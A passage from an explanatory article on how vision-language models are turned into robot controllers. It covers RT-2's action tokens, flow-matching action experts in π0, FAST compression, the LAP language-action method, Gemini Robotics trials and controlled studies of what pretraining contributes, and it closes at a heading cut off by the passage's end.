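SIMA 2 could also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. In ASKA, Gemini rated videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent trained on its own rated attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, its scores rose over successive rounds until they passed 50 across the whole set, near the scores of human players. The same kind of rating was used for training and evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini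 rates highly rather than from playing better. In a fuller version, Gemini also proposes the tasks. The method depends on pretraining for both an agent that succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts and a judge that can recognise success in a game it wasn't trained to play.

DeepMind also placed the agent in photorealistic scenes that another model, Genie 3, generated as the agent moved. The agent found its way to landmarks in cities and natural landscapes, although it had trained only in games and research simulators. The team suggests that such skills might eventually extend to a robot steered by keyboard and mouse. That interface would leave out control of individual joints and grip force, which keyboard and mouse recordings don't contain.

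## How a vision-language model is made to move a robot

SIMA 2 plays games by writing out key presses and mouse movements, which a language model already has words for. A robot arm instead needs a new gripper target several times a second, with position, angle and grip given as numbers, and web pages contain almost no data of this kind.

Engineers therefore train a vision-language model further on recordings of robots until it outputs movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model. According to Anthropic, general models that steer an arm directly do far worse than models that work through a trained policy of this kind.

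### One instruction, step by step

As described earlier, RT-2 outputs movements as text. Brohan and colleagues also trained a variant that writes a short plan before it moves, and they print its response to "Bring me a drink." The process runs as follows:

1. A camera photographs the scene. An image network divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers in the form that the language model uses for words.
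2. The language model processes these vectors together with the instruction.
3. It writes a plan, "pick 7up can".
4. It writes the next movement as eight numbers: 1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127.
5. A program converts the numbers into distances, angles and a gripper setting.
6. The robot's control software calculates which joint angles will bring the gripper to its new position, and drives the motors. The camera then takes another picture and the process repeats.

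The conversion in step 5 works like reading a ruler with 256 marks. Suppose the second number covers movement from 5 cm backwards to 5 cm forwards. Each mark stands for about 0.04 cm, so a value of 128, in the middle, means almost no movement, and 143 means about 0.6 cm forwards.

The standard version of RT-2 outputs movements without first writing a plan. Its software blocks every token that doesn't represent a valid movement, so the model can't respond to a request for a drink with text instead of an action.

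Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 on two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E did not, so they reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to represent movements. OpenVLA, a 2024 open model with seven billion weights, also reuses rare tokens this way.

This design is convenient because it adds no new parts to the model, and training is still next-token prediction. But the usual token loss ignores the distance between numbers. If the right answer is 143, the loss penalises a confident 142 as heavily as a confident 20, although the first error would barely change the robot's movement. The model has to learn from the data that neighbouring numbers mean similar movements.

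### Generating a stretch of movement at once

Generating tokens is also slow, because the model produces them one at a time. The smaller RT-2, with 5 billion weights, produced about five movements a second, which is fast enough to pick up a can but too slow to catch one. A two-armed robot with 14 motors that takes 50 commands a second would need 700 tokens for each second of movement.

Physical Intelligence's π0, from 2024, avoids this by attaching a second, much smaller network, the action expert, to the vision-language model. The action expert takes the larger model's internal states as input and outputs a "chunk", a short run of future movements, as decimal numbers. It produces the whole chunk together by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually shifts them until they form a plausible movement.

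To train the expert, the algorithm takes a recorded chunk $a$ and random noise $z$ of the same size, and blends them in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z + \tau\,a$$

The expert sees the blend, the proportion, the camera images $o$ and the instruction $i$. It learns to predict the direction $v$ that leads from the noise to the recorded movement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \big\lVert\, v(x_\tau, \tau, o, i) - (a - z) \,\big\rVert^2$$

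For a single number instead of a chunk, if the recorded movement is 4 cm and the noise is −2, the correct direction is 4 − (−2) = 6. When the robot is working, the expert starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps. Ten steps of 0.6 would take the number from −2 to 4.

Starting from noise helps because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose that half of the demonstrators passed an obstacle 4 cm to the left and half 4 cm to the right. A network trained to predict one number with the smallest squared error would output the average, 0, and the robot would hit the obstacle. With flow matching, a well-trained expert ends near −4 from some starting noise and near 4 from the rest, so the robot passes on one side or the other. A model that outputs tokens can also represent both options, by giving high probability to two separate numbers, but flow matching is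 faster and has finer resolution.

### Compressed tokens

Another way to speed things up is to keep tokens but use fewer of them. At 50 commands a second, each command is nearly identical to the one before, so a model can reach a low loss by copying its last output while learning little about the task.

FAST, a method from Physical Intelligence, compresses movements into tokens, much as JPEG compresses photographs. It describes a stretch of movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounds the sizes of the waves so that negligible ones become zero, and merges common combinations into single tokens. A smooth reach across a table consists mostly of slow waves, so it needs fewer tokens than a jerky movement.

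π0.5 uses both methods. FAST tokens teach the vision-language model about movement, and an action expert with flow matching controls the robot.

### Movements described in words

The action tokens in RT-2 and FAST are unrelated to what those tokens meant in pretraining, if they meant anything. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) replaced them with phrases such as "move forward 5 cm" and "tilt forward 45 degrees". They expected a model to keep more of what it learned in pretraining if movements were described in the language it was pretrained on.

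A program generates the phrases from the recorded positions of the gripper by filling in a template with a verb, a direction, an amount and a unit. "Forward" is ambiguous because the gripper can point in a different direction from the robot. Half of the phrases therefore describe the movement relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper, and the prompt specifies which.

Each phrase gives only the net movement over a chunk. If the gripper rises 10 cm to clear a cup and comes down 10 cm on the other side, the phrase includes no vertical movement, and a robot that followed it literally would knock over the cup. Generating phrases also takes time. Zha and colleagues list three earlier systems that put movements into words or strings of digits, which ran at 0.2 to 4 updates a second.

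LAP therefore uses the phrases only in training. When the robot is working, the language model generates no text. An action expert like the one in π0.5 reads the larger model's internal states and supplies movements at 25 updates a second on a single consumer graphics card. Training on the phrases helps by shaping those internal states.

They also make it easy to turn robot recordings into questions and answers. For example, the model has to describe how the gripper moved, given two pictures from before and after the movement. Zha and colleagues report that adding such questions improved performance further.

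### How robot training erases what the model knew

A vision-language model uses the same weights for every task, so training it to predict wrist angles also changes the weights it uses to recognise a strawberry. The robot data won't correct the damage unless it includes strawberries. Robot data is also narrow; RT-2's recordings cover seven skills, such as picking up objects and opening drawers, in an office kitchen. SIMA 2 had the same problem when its science scores fell after training on games.

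An action expert can add to the damage. It starts with random weights, so its first predictions are useless, and the training that corrects those errors also changes the weights of the larger model.

The oldest remedy is to keep showing the model web data during robot training. Brohan and colleagues mixed captioned pictures and questions about images into every batch, with robot data making up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. They compared this with training on robot data alone, and tested both versions of the PaLI-X model on objects, backgrounds and rooms that the recordings did not include:

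| Size of RT-2 | Robot data only | Robot and web data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion weights | 42% | 44% |
| 55 billion weights | 52% | 63% |

The larger model improved in five of the six test categories and stayed level in the other. The smaller model gained 2 points overall, but its scores in individual categories swung widely in both directions. Its success rate rose from 24% to 60% with the easier new objects and fell from 50% to 29% against the harder new backgrounds. The researchers ran each instruction between one and five times, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

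Brohan and colleagues attribute the gain to the model forgetting less. That is plausible, and it would explain why the larger model, which presumably had more to forget, gained more. But they measured success at moving objects, not how much knowledge each version kept. Varied data can also improve a model by stopping it from fitting the robot recordings too closely.

The other remedy, knowledge insulation, prevents the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language model. LAP's total loss has two parts:

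$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}$$

The first part is the error in the expert's movements, the second is the error in predicting the phrases, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. With insulation, the training algorithm discards the correction that the first part would otherwise make to the vision-language model, so only the second part adjusts it. The expert still takes the larger model's internal states as input.

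Insulation only works if the larger model learns about movement from another source. Training purely on web pictures doesn't reward a model for tracking the exact distance between a gripper and a cup, and the expert can't use information the larger model hasn't captured. The larger model learns this information from the phrases in LAP and from the FAST tokens in π0.5.

Zha and colleagues say that insulation helps preserve the pretrained model's knowledge and makes training more stable, though their method doesn't strictly require it. Their main experiment compares LAP with π0.5, which differs only in using FAST tokens instead of phrases to train the larger model. The gap between the two on unfamiliar robots, described below, therefore measures what the wording contributes.

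### What web knowledge gave RT-2

In 2023, Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier Google system that had trained on the same robot recordings but had no pretrained vision-language model inside it. The success rates were:

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X | RT-2 from PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
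| New kinds of instruction | 17% | 60% | 40% |

Pretraining on web data made no difference to tasks the robot had been trained on. It roughly doubled success when the surroundings changed, and helped most when the instruction required knowledge that the recordings lacked. For example, the robot had to move a can to a picture of a heart, choose a healthy snack or follow requests in German or Spanish.

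The PaLI-X version of RT-2 followed 82% of the instructions that involved symbols, compared with 36% for the PaLM-E version. The PaLM-E version did better on instructions that required arithmetic, such as moving a banana to the sum of two plus one, following 35% of them compared with 25% for the PaLI-X version. Brohan and colleagues attribute this advantage to pretraining, because PaLI-X had trained mostly on visual material. If they are right, a robot's ability to reason about instructions depends on the data its model was trained on before it learned to control the robot.

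The comparison with RT-1 combines the effect of pretraining with that of size, because RT-1 has 35 million weights and the largest RT-2 has 55 billion. PaLM-E's pretraining data also included pictures of robots in similar scenes, with questions about planning, although none of those examples included movements.

Web knowledge did not give RT-2 any new movements, and the researchers hadn't expected it to. The robot did badly at picking up objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding towels. In a separate set-up where an arm pushes objects around a table, the model had practised with blocks. When asked to push a pen, it went to the right object, but the pen rolled off the table. Many web pages mention that pens roll, but the model had not practised pushing anything that rolls.

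### Unfamiliar homes

Later systems train the same kind of pretrained model on more varied robot data. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes and tested it in homes outside the training data, where it put clothes in laundry baskets, tidied objects away and made beds. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that π0.5's performance approached that of a model trained in the test homes.

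That result bears on how much action data a robot needs, because once the recordings cover enough different homes, data from one more home adds little. But the robot often failed on its first try, and transfer to a new room may be easier than transfer to new conditions. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody had tested kitchen robots on variations such as dried food instead of fresh, or a nearly full dishwasher.

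Its successor, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home. Physical Intelligence reports success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans.

Precise movements still take a lot of practice on the particular task. Physical Intelligence's robots attempted the Robot Olympics, a set of challenges that included turning a key in a lock, with less than nine hours of extra data for most tasks. They succeeded about 52% of the time on average. The designer of the challenges explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that the robots turned the key and spread peanut butter by sight, after people had steered them through each task hundreds of times. He had expected both tasks to require a sense of touch. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time.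 For a messier version of the task, it used 3,000 demonstrations and the robot succeeded 40% of the time.

### Unfamiliar robots

Vision-language-action models handle a new room better than a new robot. Zha and colleagues found that leading models rarely work on a new robot without further training, even if it differs only in its gripper or the position of its wrist camera. Collecting more data to fix this is expensive, because a research group can film in another kitchen far more easily than it can buy another kind of robot. Open X-Embodiment, the largest shared collection of robot recordings, covers only a few dozen types of robot.

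LAP succeeded in more than 50% of attempts on robots it had never trained on, about twice the rate of the strongest earlier models and roughly 30 percentage points higher. With some training on a new robot or a harder task, LAP matched earlier results with as little as 40% of the data.

The result is good evidence that the form of the training data matters as well as its amount, because LAP used existing public recordings and trained for only about ten hours on 64 specialised chips. "Move left 5 cm" means the same thing for any arm, unlike a set of joint angles. But such phrases describe where a gripper goes, so they would be a poor way to describe how a walking robot balances or how a hand moves its fingers. A robot that fails nearly half the time is also of little practical use without further training.

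Google DeepMind instead adapts its models to each robot with a small amount of new data. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, states that the smallest model in that family adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and sensors. For the previous generation, Google DeepMind (2025) claimed that movements learned on one robot carried over to another without such adaptation. The announcements give no success rate for either claim, so neither can be compared with LAP's 50%.

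The same announcement from July 2026 presents the first Gemini model to control a whole humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2. In the demonstrations, the robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. It also ties knots and seals a plastic bag using a hand with 22 separately controlled movements. The demonstrations show that the model can do such things at least once, but not how often it fails.

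### Reliability outside the laboratory

Rivière and Denain wrote their review to separate what robots can do in a video from what they can do at work. They rated 14 tasks in February 2026 by reliability, speed and transfer to new objects and places, and took whichever robot did each task best. Some of their findings for tasks that involve handling objects were:

| Task | Rating | Reliability | Speed | Transfer shown |
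|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | In production | Over 99% | Close to human | Thousands of kinds of object, in a controlled space |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in the laboratory | About 95% | 4 times slower | None |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the laboratory | 75% to 95%, depending on the item | 5 times slower for towels, 10 or more for jeans | New homes and new items |
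| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | Often fails at the first try | Slow | New homes and new items |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits | Often low or unclear | 3 to 5 times slower | None |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None |

A slow robot can still be useful, because it can work 20 hours a day, and someone who is out of the house doesn't mind if the laundry takes half an hour. Rivière and Denain regard transfer as the main obstacle, because most demonstrations show a robot trained on one task in one place. They advise against assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has shown that it does.

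Robots that only have to get from one place to another were well ahead of robots that handle objects, and were already delivering food in several cities and inspecting undersea pipelines. A robot can be 10 cm off course and still cross a room, but with the same error it would miss a glass it was reaching for.

Commercial use is also poor evidence of what pretraining contributes. Robots in production did simple tasks that purpose-built systems already did well, while the companies attempting the hardest tasks all relied on pretrained models. The closest exception is DYNA Robotics, whose robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% of the towels passing inspection. Because towels are much alike, this required great reliability but very little transfer.

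Many of the figures in the review come from the companies that made the robots. Independent testing is rare because every attempt requires a real robot and somebody to reset the scene. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments such as RoboArena, a community-run service that tests competing policies and rates them the way chess players are rated. This gives a trustworthy ranking from relatively few trials, but a rating doesn't measure how many parts a robot will drop in a factory.

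Google DeepMind released its next model in November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, and Google DeepMind claims on its product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that the model can control robots of any shape or size. The measured results are narrower than that claim and come from company tests on more than 200 real tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to the earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

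A relative gain is hard to interpret without the starting point. An increase of 100% could take a robot from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology publication, gives the actual rates for three tasks:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a mug off its hook and putting it on the table | 29% | 75% |
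| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

All three gains are above the range for whole types of task, so these are probably among the most favourable examples. They still show progress on tool use, one of RT-2's weak points. The robot's skills remain uneven, though, since it still fails about half the time with a brush and dustpan.

The model has had one trial in working factories, in which Apollo 2 robots sorted parts at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked metal brackets from loose bins in the order the production line needed and placed them in matching containers. One Gemini model tracked the job's progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and the system succeeded 96% of the time. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credits a few weeks of additional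 training and says performance dropped only slightly on the real line.

The trial was a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from another Chinese news site, notes that the company did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was running. The number of attempts affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would put it within a percentage point or two of 96%.

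A 96% success rate is not high for a production line either. If it applies to single brackets and failures are independent, a set of ten would be complete and correct only about 66% of the time. The warehouse robots in Epoch's review succeed with more than 99% of items, and possibly 99.9%, so Apollo 2 failed at least four times as often, and perhaps forty times.

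## Robot policies with and without pretraining: controlled comparisons

RT-2's advantage over RT-1 could have come from its size as well as its pretraining. In 2026, three research groups controlled for size. Each trained the same network on the same robot recordings, starting either from a pretrained vision-language model or from random weights.

### One network, two starting points

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the robot-specific part of the network as small as possible. They added one input token to the vision-language model, and a small network that turns the model's output at that token into a short sequence of movements. These additions made up less than 1% of the weights. The policy received one camera image and the instruction, but no readings from the robot's joints.

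They compared starting weights on two tests:

- Calvin gives a simulated arm a chain of five tabletop tasks, in a scene coloured differently from the three it trained in, and counts how many it completes in a row.
- SimplerEnv takes policies trained on recordings of a real arm and tests them in a simulated copy of its surroundings, on tasks such as picking up a carrot and stacking cubes.

| Model | Calvin, from scratch | Calvin, pretrained | SimplerEnv, from scratch | SimplerEnv, pretrained |
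|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.38 | 3.86 | 15.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.77 | 4.06 | 18.2% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma | 1.13 | 3.51 | 14.5% | 55.3% |

Calvin's scoring magnifies the difference. If a policy completes each task with probability $p$, the expected number of tasks it completes in a row is $p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5$. An average of 1.38 corresponds to a success rate of about 60% per task, and 3.86 to about 91%. The drop in failures from about 40% to 9% is still a large improvement.

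*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using Qwen3-VL-4B with two action modules, a small network and a larger one like π0's action expert. Besides SimplerEnv, it uses ten long simulated tabletop tasks for one arm from LIBERO and 24 household tasks from RoboCasa, in which the policy controls the arms, hands and waist of a simulated humanoid.

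| Test | Small module, from scratch | Small module, pretrained | Larger module, from scratch | Larger module, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, long tasks | 66.6% | 92.4% | 68.6% | 91.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.4% | 45.8% | 28.9% | 50.5% |
| RoboCasa | 20.3% | 49.5% | 30.1% | 51.7% |

Pretraining added 26 to 29 points with the small action module and 22 to 23 with the larger one. On SimplerEnv and RoboCasa, the larger module added nearly 10 points to the models trained from scratch and less than 5 to the pretrained ones. A more capable action module can therefore make up for a little of the benefit of pretraining.

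In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared five sets of starting weights for robot policies. They trained each policy on data from several benchmarks at once, including RoboTwin, which tests a two-armed robot on 50 tasks.

| Starting weights | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, same arm as above | RoboTwin, varied scenes | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 24.8% | 59.8% | 28.8% |
| Florence-2 | 93.2% | 53.4% | 79.1% | 39.2% |
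| Qwen2.5-VL | 95.5% | 65.6% | 85.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 97.8% | 70.2% | 87.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.2% | 71.3% | 88.4% | 56.1% |

The RoboCasa results also give a rough estimate of how much training data pretraining saves. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a policy on RoboCasa alone, starting from Qwen3-VL, and it reached 39.4% with 100 demonstrations per task. The policy with random starting weights reached only 28.8%, even with 1,000 demonstrations per task and the data from all the other benchmarks. If that policy was trained well enough for a fair comparison, pretraining on images and text reduced the number of demonstrations needed by more than 90%.

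### Did the models trained from scratch have a fair chance?

A network that starts with billions of random weights has to learn to see, read and move from a few tens of thousands of recordings. The training settings may also have put it at a disadvantage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried four learning rates on pretrained models, then used the same settings for the models trained from scratch. Models trained from scratch often need higher learning rates, so the published gaps are probably somewhat too large.

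Excessive size doesn't seem to explain them, however. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better from scratch than the 3-billion-weight version on both tests, although a model too large for its data should have done worse. A policy with only 49 million weights in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) completed 78.1% of LIBERO tasks when its vision encoder started from random weights, almost the same as the 77.5% for the far larger network in the table above.

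In simulated locomotion, pretraining on meaningless data helped as much as pretraining on Wikipedia, but none of these groups tried it. Some of the gain here could likewise come from weights that are merely easier to fine-tune. This probably does not explain most of the gain, because recognising a carrot in a new scene requires far more visual knowledge than keeping a simulated body upright.

All of the comparisons with random weights also took place in simulation. Ye and colleagues tested only the pretrained version of their policy on real arms. The closest real-world evidence is Cowling's experiment, in which a small policy trained from scratch overtook π0.5 once it had 100 demonstrations. The two policies used different networks, so this result doesn't contradict those above, but it suggests that a developer with one narrow task and plenty of demonstrations may not need a pretrained model.

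### Do models that answer questions better make better robots?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether vision-language models that score higher on question-answering tests make better robot policies, as they should if pretraining helps by teaching a general understanding of images and text. Across nine models, the correlation between question-answering scores and robot success was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on the long LIBERO tasks. With only nine models, a correlation weaker than about 0.67 could easily be due to chance, so the two negative values are consistent with no relationship.

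Even the correlation on Calvin may be weak evidence about general ability, because it mostly reflects a gap between the Qwen models and the rest. The six Qwen models completed between 3.86 and 4.14 tasks in a row on average, and the three others between 3.10 and 3.51. Within the Qwen family, the smallest model did best.

KosMos-2, a 2023 model with 1.7 billion weights, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerEnv, with a score of 60.4%. Its lead came from stacking cubes, where it succeeded in 7 of 24 attempts and no other model succeeded more than once. A few attempts can therefore change the rankings on SimplerEnv.

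Newer models mostly did better in the results from Ye and colleagues, which seems to conflict with the findings above. But the three Qwen models were within 6 points of one another on every test in the table, while every pretrained model beat the randomly initialized one by at least 10. The paper also gives two SimplerEnv scores, 65.2% and 70.2%, for what appears to be the same policy. Starting with some vision-language pretraining evidently matters much more than which recent Qwen model is used.

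Developers have also tried to prepare models for robot work by training them to answer questions about physical scenes, such as which of two objects is closer or which way a gripper will move next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested seven kinds of extra training, mostly on such questions. All seven slightly lowered the result on Calvin, by 0.01 to 0.18 tasks. Training on one set of questions raised the model's score on that set's own test by 60% but didn't improve the robot's performance.

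Lin, Huang and colleagues tested seven types of training material and got more mixed results. With the small action module, all seven improved scores on the long LIBERO tasks by 0.6 to 4 points but lowered them on SimplerEnv by up to 8 points. RoboCasa scores changed by at most 2 points. Training on pointing to objects was the most reliable type, and on both LIBERO and RoboCasa it worked better alone than mixed with the other six.

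They also found one reason such training can backfire. For the results above, they trained mainly a small set of added weights and left most of the original ones unchanged. When they trained every weight on the pointing exercises, the model answered the exercises better, but its score on a general test of image understanding fell from 84.2 to 68.2. Its average robot success was 68.8%, compared with 73.2% when they trained mainly the added weights and 71.4% with no extra training.

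Training on extra robot data can be similarly harmful. When Ye and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL on the shared Open X-Embodiment recordings, its score on RoboCasa fell from 53.8% to 27.8%, about the same as starting from random weights. Lin, Huang and colleagues instead used recordings of a two-armed robot more like the one in RoboCasa, and their score rose from 49.5% to 52.0%, or to 54.0% with the gentler method.

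### How much of the benefit is visual?

To see which parts of a vision-language model have to change for robot control, Zhang, Chen and colleagues froze one part at a time during robot training. The table shows the number of Calvin tasks completed in a row:

| Model | All weights trained | Word embeddings frozen | Vision encoder frozen | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 3.85 | 2.86 | 1.38 |
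| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 3.87 | 2.82 | 1.77 |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 3.49 | 0.50 | 1.13 |

The pattern was the same on SimplerEnv. PaliGemma performed even worse with its pretrained vision encoder frozen than with the whole network trained from random weights. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is vision rather than language.

The experiment supports the part of that conclusion about vision, but it doesn't show that language knowledge is unimportant. Word embeddings only give each token its initial vector. The language layers that interpret those vectors kept their pretrained weights and remained trainable. Freezing part of a model also measures how much that part needs to change, not how much its pretraining contributed. If the embeddings already represent "pick up the carrot" well, freezing them doesn't hurt performance, however useful they are.

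In a further experiment, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict movements from photographs of a real robot, then built a policy on it with the vision encoder frozen. The policy scored 45.7% on SimplerEnv when the earlier training had included the encoder, 28.0% when it had changed only the language layers, and 27.6% without that training. This suggests that pretraining on web images leaves out details that matter for control. For example, a model can answer most questions about a photograph of a cup without knowing the exact angle of its handle.

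*From Pixels to Actions* (2026) supports this with a different design, a policy that has no separate vision encoder and passes lightly processed pieces of the image through the same layers as the words. In controlled comparisons, this policy outperformed encoder-based ones. Training all the weights of the encoder-based models narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Lin, Huang and colleagues also froze the entire vision-language model and trained only the action module. With the small module, success was 1% or less on all three tests. With the larger one, it was 44% on the long LIBERO tasks and about 15% on the other two tests, well below the same network trained from scratch. Pretraining thus helped mainly as a starting point for further learning. The frozen model may still contain some of the relevant knowledge in a form that a new module can't easily use, since *VLMs are Native Action Models*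 (2026) reports that pretrained models can output usable robot actions without robot training if the format suits them.

The small policy from Chen and colleagues does not use a vision-language model. Starting its vision encoder from DINOv2, which was pretrained on images without captions, raised success on LIBERO from 78.1% to 97.0%. This 19-point gain almost equals the 20 points that Ye and colleagues gained by starting from Qwen3-VL, so image pretraining alone can apparently provide nearly all of the benefit on this benchmark. Again, the encoder needed further training, since freezing it lowered success by 19.8 points.

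LIBERO, however, is a weak test of whether language knowledge helps, because its test scenes closely resemble the training scenes and its instructions come from a short fixed list. Chen and colleagues also tried removing the instruction. Success fell from 95.8% to 9.2% on the LIBERO tasks where the picture alone doesn't reveal the goal, but rose slightly on RoboTwin, where the policy can guess the task from the picture and so doesn't need to understand the instruction.

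### A task that requires outside knowledge

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, designed a task that a policy can't complete from robot data alone. A simulated arm has to pick up a cube and put it on one of three emoji cards, following a written description. Fewer than 5% of the emoji concepts appear in the robot recordings, while web data is full of them. The researchers split success into two parts:

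$$\text{overall success} = \text{movement success} \times \text{recognition success}$$

Movement succeeds if the cube lands on any card, and recognition succeeds if that card is the right one. If a policy places the cube on a card 90% of the time but picks among three cards at random, its overall success rate is 90% × 1/3 = 30%, and most of its failures come from recognition.

A policy first trained on 913,000 robot recordings learned the movement quickly, but it often chose the wrong card when the emoji was new. A policy trained directly from the vision-language model could choose the right card more than 90% of the time, but it took longer to learn the movement. The robot data thus helped with movement, while vision-language pretraining provided the ability to recognize the emoji, which a large amount of robot training weakened. The result doesn't separate the effect of text from that of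 images, because matching a description to an emoji requires having seen pictures paired with words.

### Learning movements from words without pictures

A policy can also have language knowledge and fail to use it. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a policy built on InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model, to follow instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". With the matching picture, it moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases. When they kept the instruction but used a picture from a movement in the opposite direction, it did so in only 35% of cases, which is worse than chance. The policy had learned to infer the movement largely from the picture.

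To counter this, they cut 9,560 existing demonstrations into 33,116 short segments, each with its own description of the movement. They then trained the model on the descriptions, the robot's joint readings and the movements, with the images hidden. For comparison, another copy trained on the same segments with the images visible. All versions then had the same fine-tuning, with images, on LIBERO, on a set of simulated tasks called MetaWorld, or on a real arm:

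| Training before fine-tuning | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 92.9% | 38.3% |
| Segments with images | 79.8% | 94.4% | 48.3% |
| Segments without images | 83.0% | 95.3% | 81.7% |
| Both, mixed together | 87.5% | 95.8% | 83.3% |

All four versions started from InternVL3-1B, so the first row is not a from-scratch result. The experiment measures the effect of a better way of using robot data on top of pretraining, not the value of pretraining.

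Hiding the images helped most on the real arm, probably because the policy needed the instruction to identify the target in those tasks. The robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places or set a drink in one of nine squares, and the scene looked the same whichever target the instruction named. Each policy made only 60 attempts in total, but a difference of 33 points is too large to be chance.

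*APT* (2026) uses the reverse order, in which the action module first learns from images and movements without language, and instructions come later. It also reports better performance on new instructions. Both methods include a stage in which the policy can't rely on pictures and words together, and that may matter more than which of them it learns from first.

### An experiment to separate text from images

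The comparisons with random weights all removed image and text pretraining together. Some earlier experiments, such as the one with GPT-2 in a simulated household, started from text pretraining alone, but their policies had no cameras. The policy from Chen and colleagues started from image pretraining alone, except for a tiny pretrained text encoder. No published study appears to compare text-only and image-only starting weights in the same camera-guided robot policy.

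Such an experiment would train one network on the same robot data from five starting points:

| Starting point | Language layers | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Random |
| Text only | From a language model | Random |
| Images only | Random | From a network trained on images without captions |
| Text and images, learned separately | From a language model | From a network trained on images without captions |
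| Text and images, learned together | From a vision-language model | From the same vision-language model |

The third and fourth starting points would need an encoder trained on pictures alone, such as DINOv2, because most vision-language models use encoders that have already learned some language from captioned pictures. The difference between the last two rows would then show what a model gains from seeing pictures and words together.

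Each version would need its own search for a good learning rate, and a sixth version pretrained on random symbols would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on the content of the pretraining data. The tests should include familiar tasks, new scenes, and instructions that require outside knowledge, as in the emoji task. Repeating the training with different numbers of demonstrations would show how much robot data text pretraining saves.

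If text mainly helps a robot understand what people ask for, the text-only start should help little on LIBERO but a lot with unfamiliar instructions. If it also teaches general ways of processing sequences, as the household experiment with scrambled words tentatively suggests, it should help even when the picture makes the task obvious. The experiment would not be especially expensive, since the pretrained parts are freely available and Ye and colleagues trained their LIBERO policy on eight GPUs.

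## Robots directed through plans and code

A language model can also direct a robot by writing a plan or program that existing controllers turn into motion. The model then mostly needs knowledge that people write down, such as the order of steps in a task or the commands a machine accepts, so text pretraining should contribute more here than it does to a vision-language-action model. Someone still has to build or train the controllers, and results depend heavily on how much of the task they handle.

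### From plausible plans to possible ones

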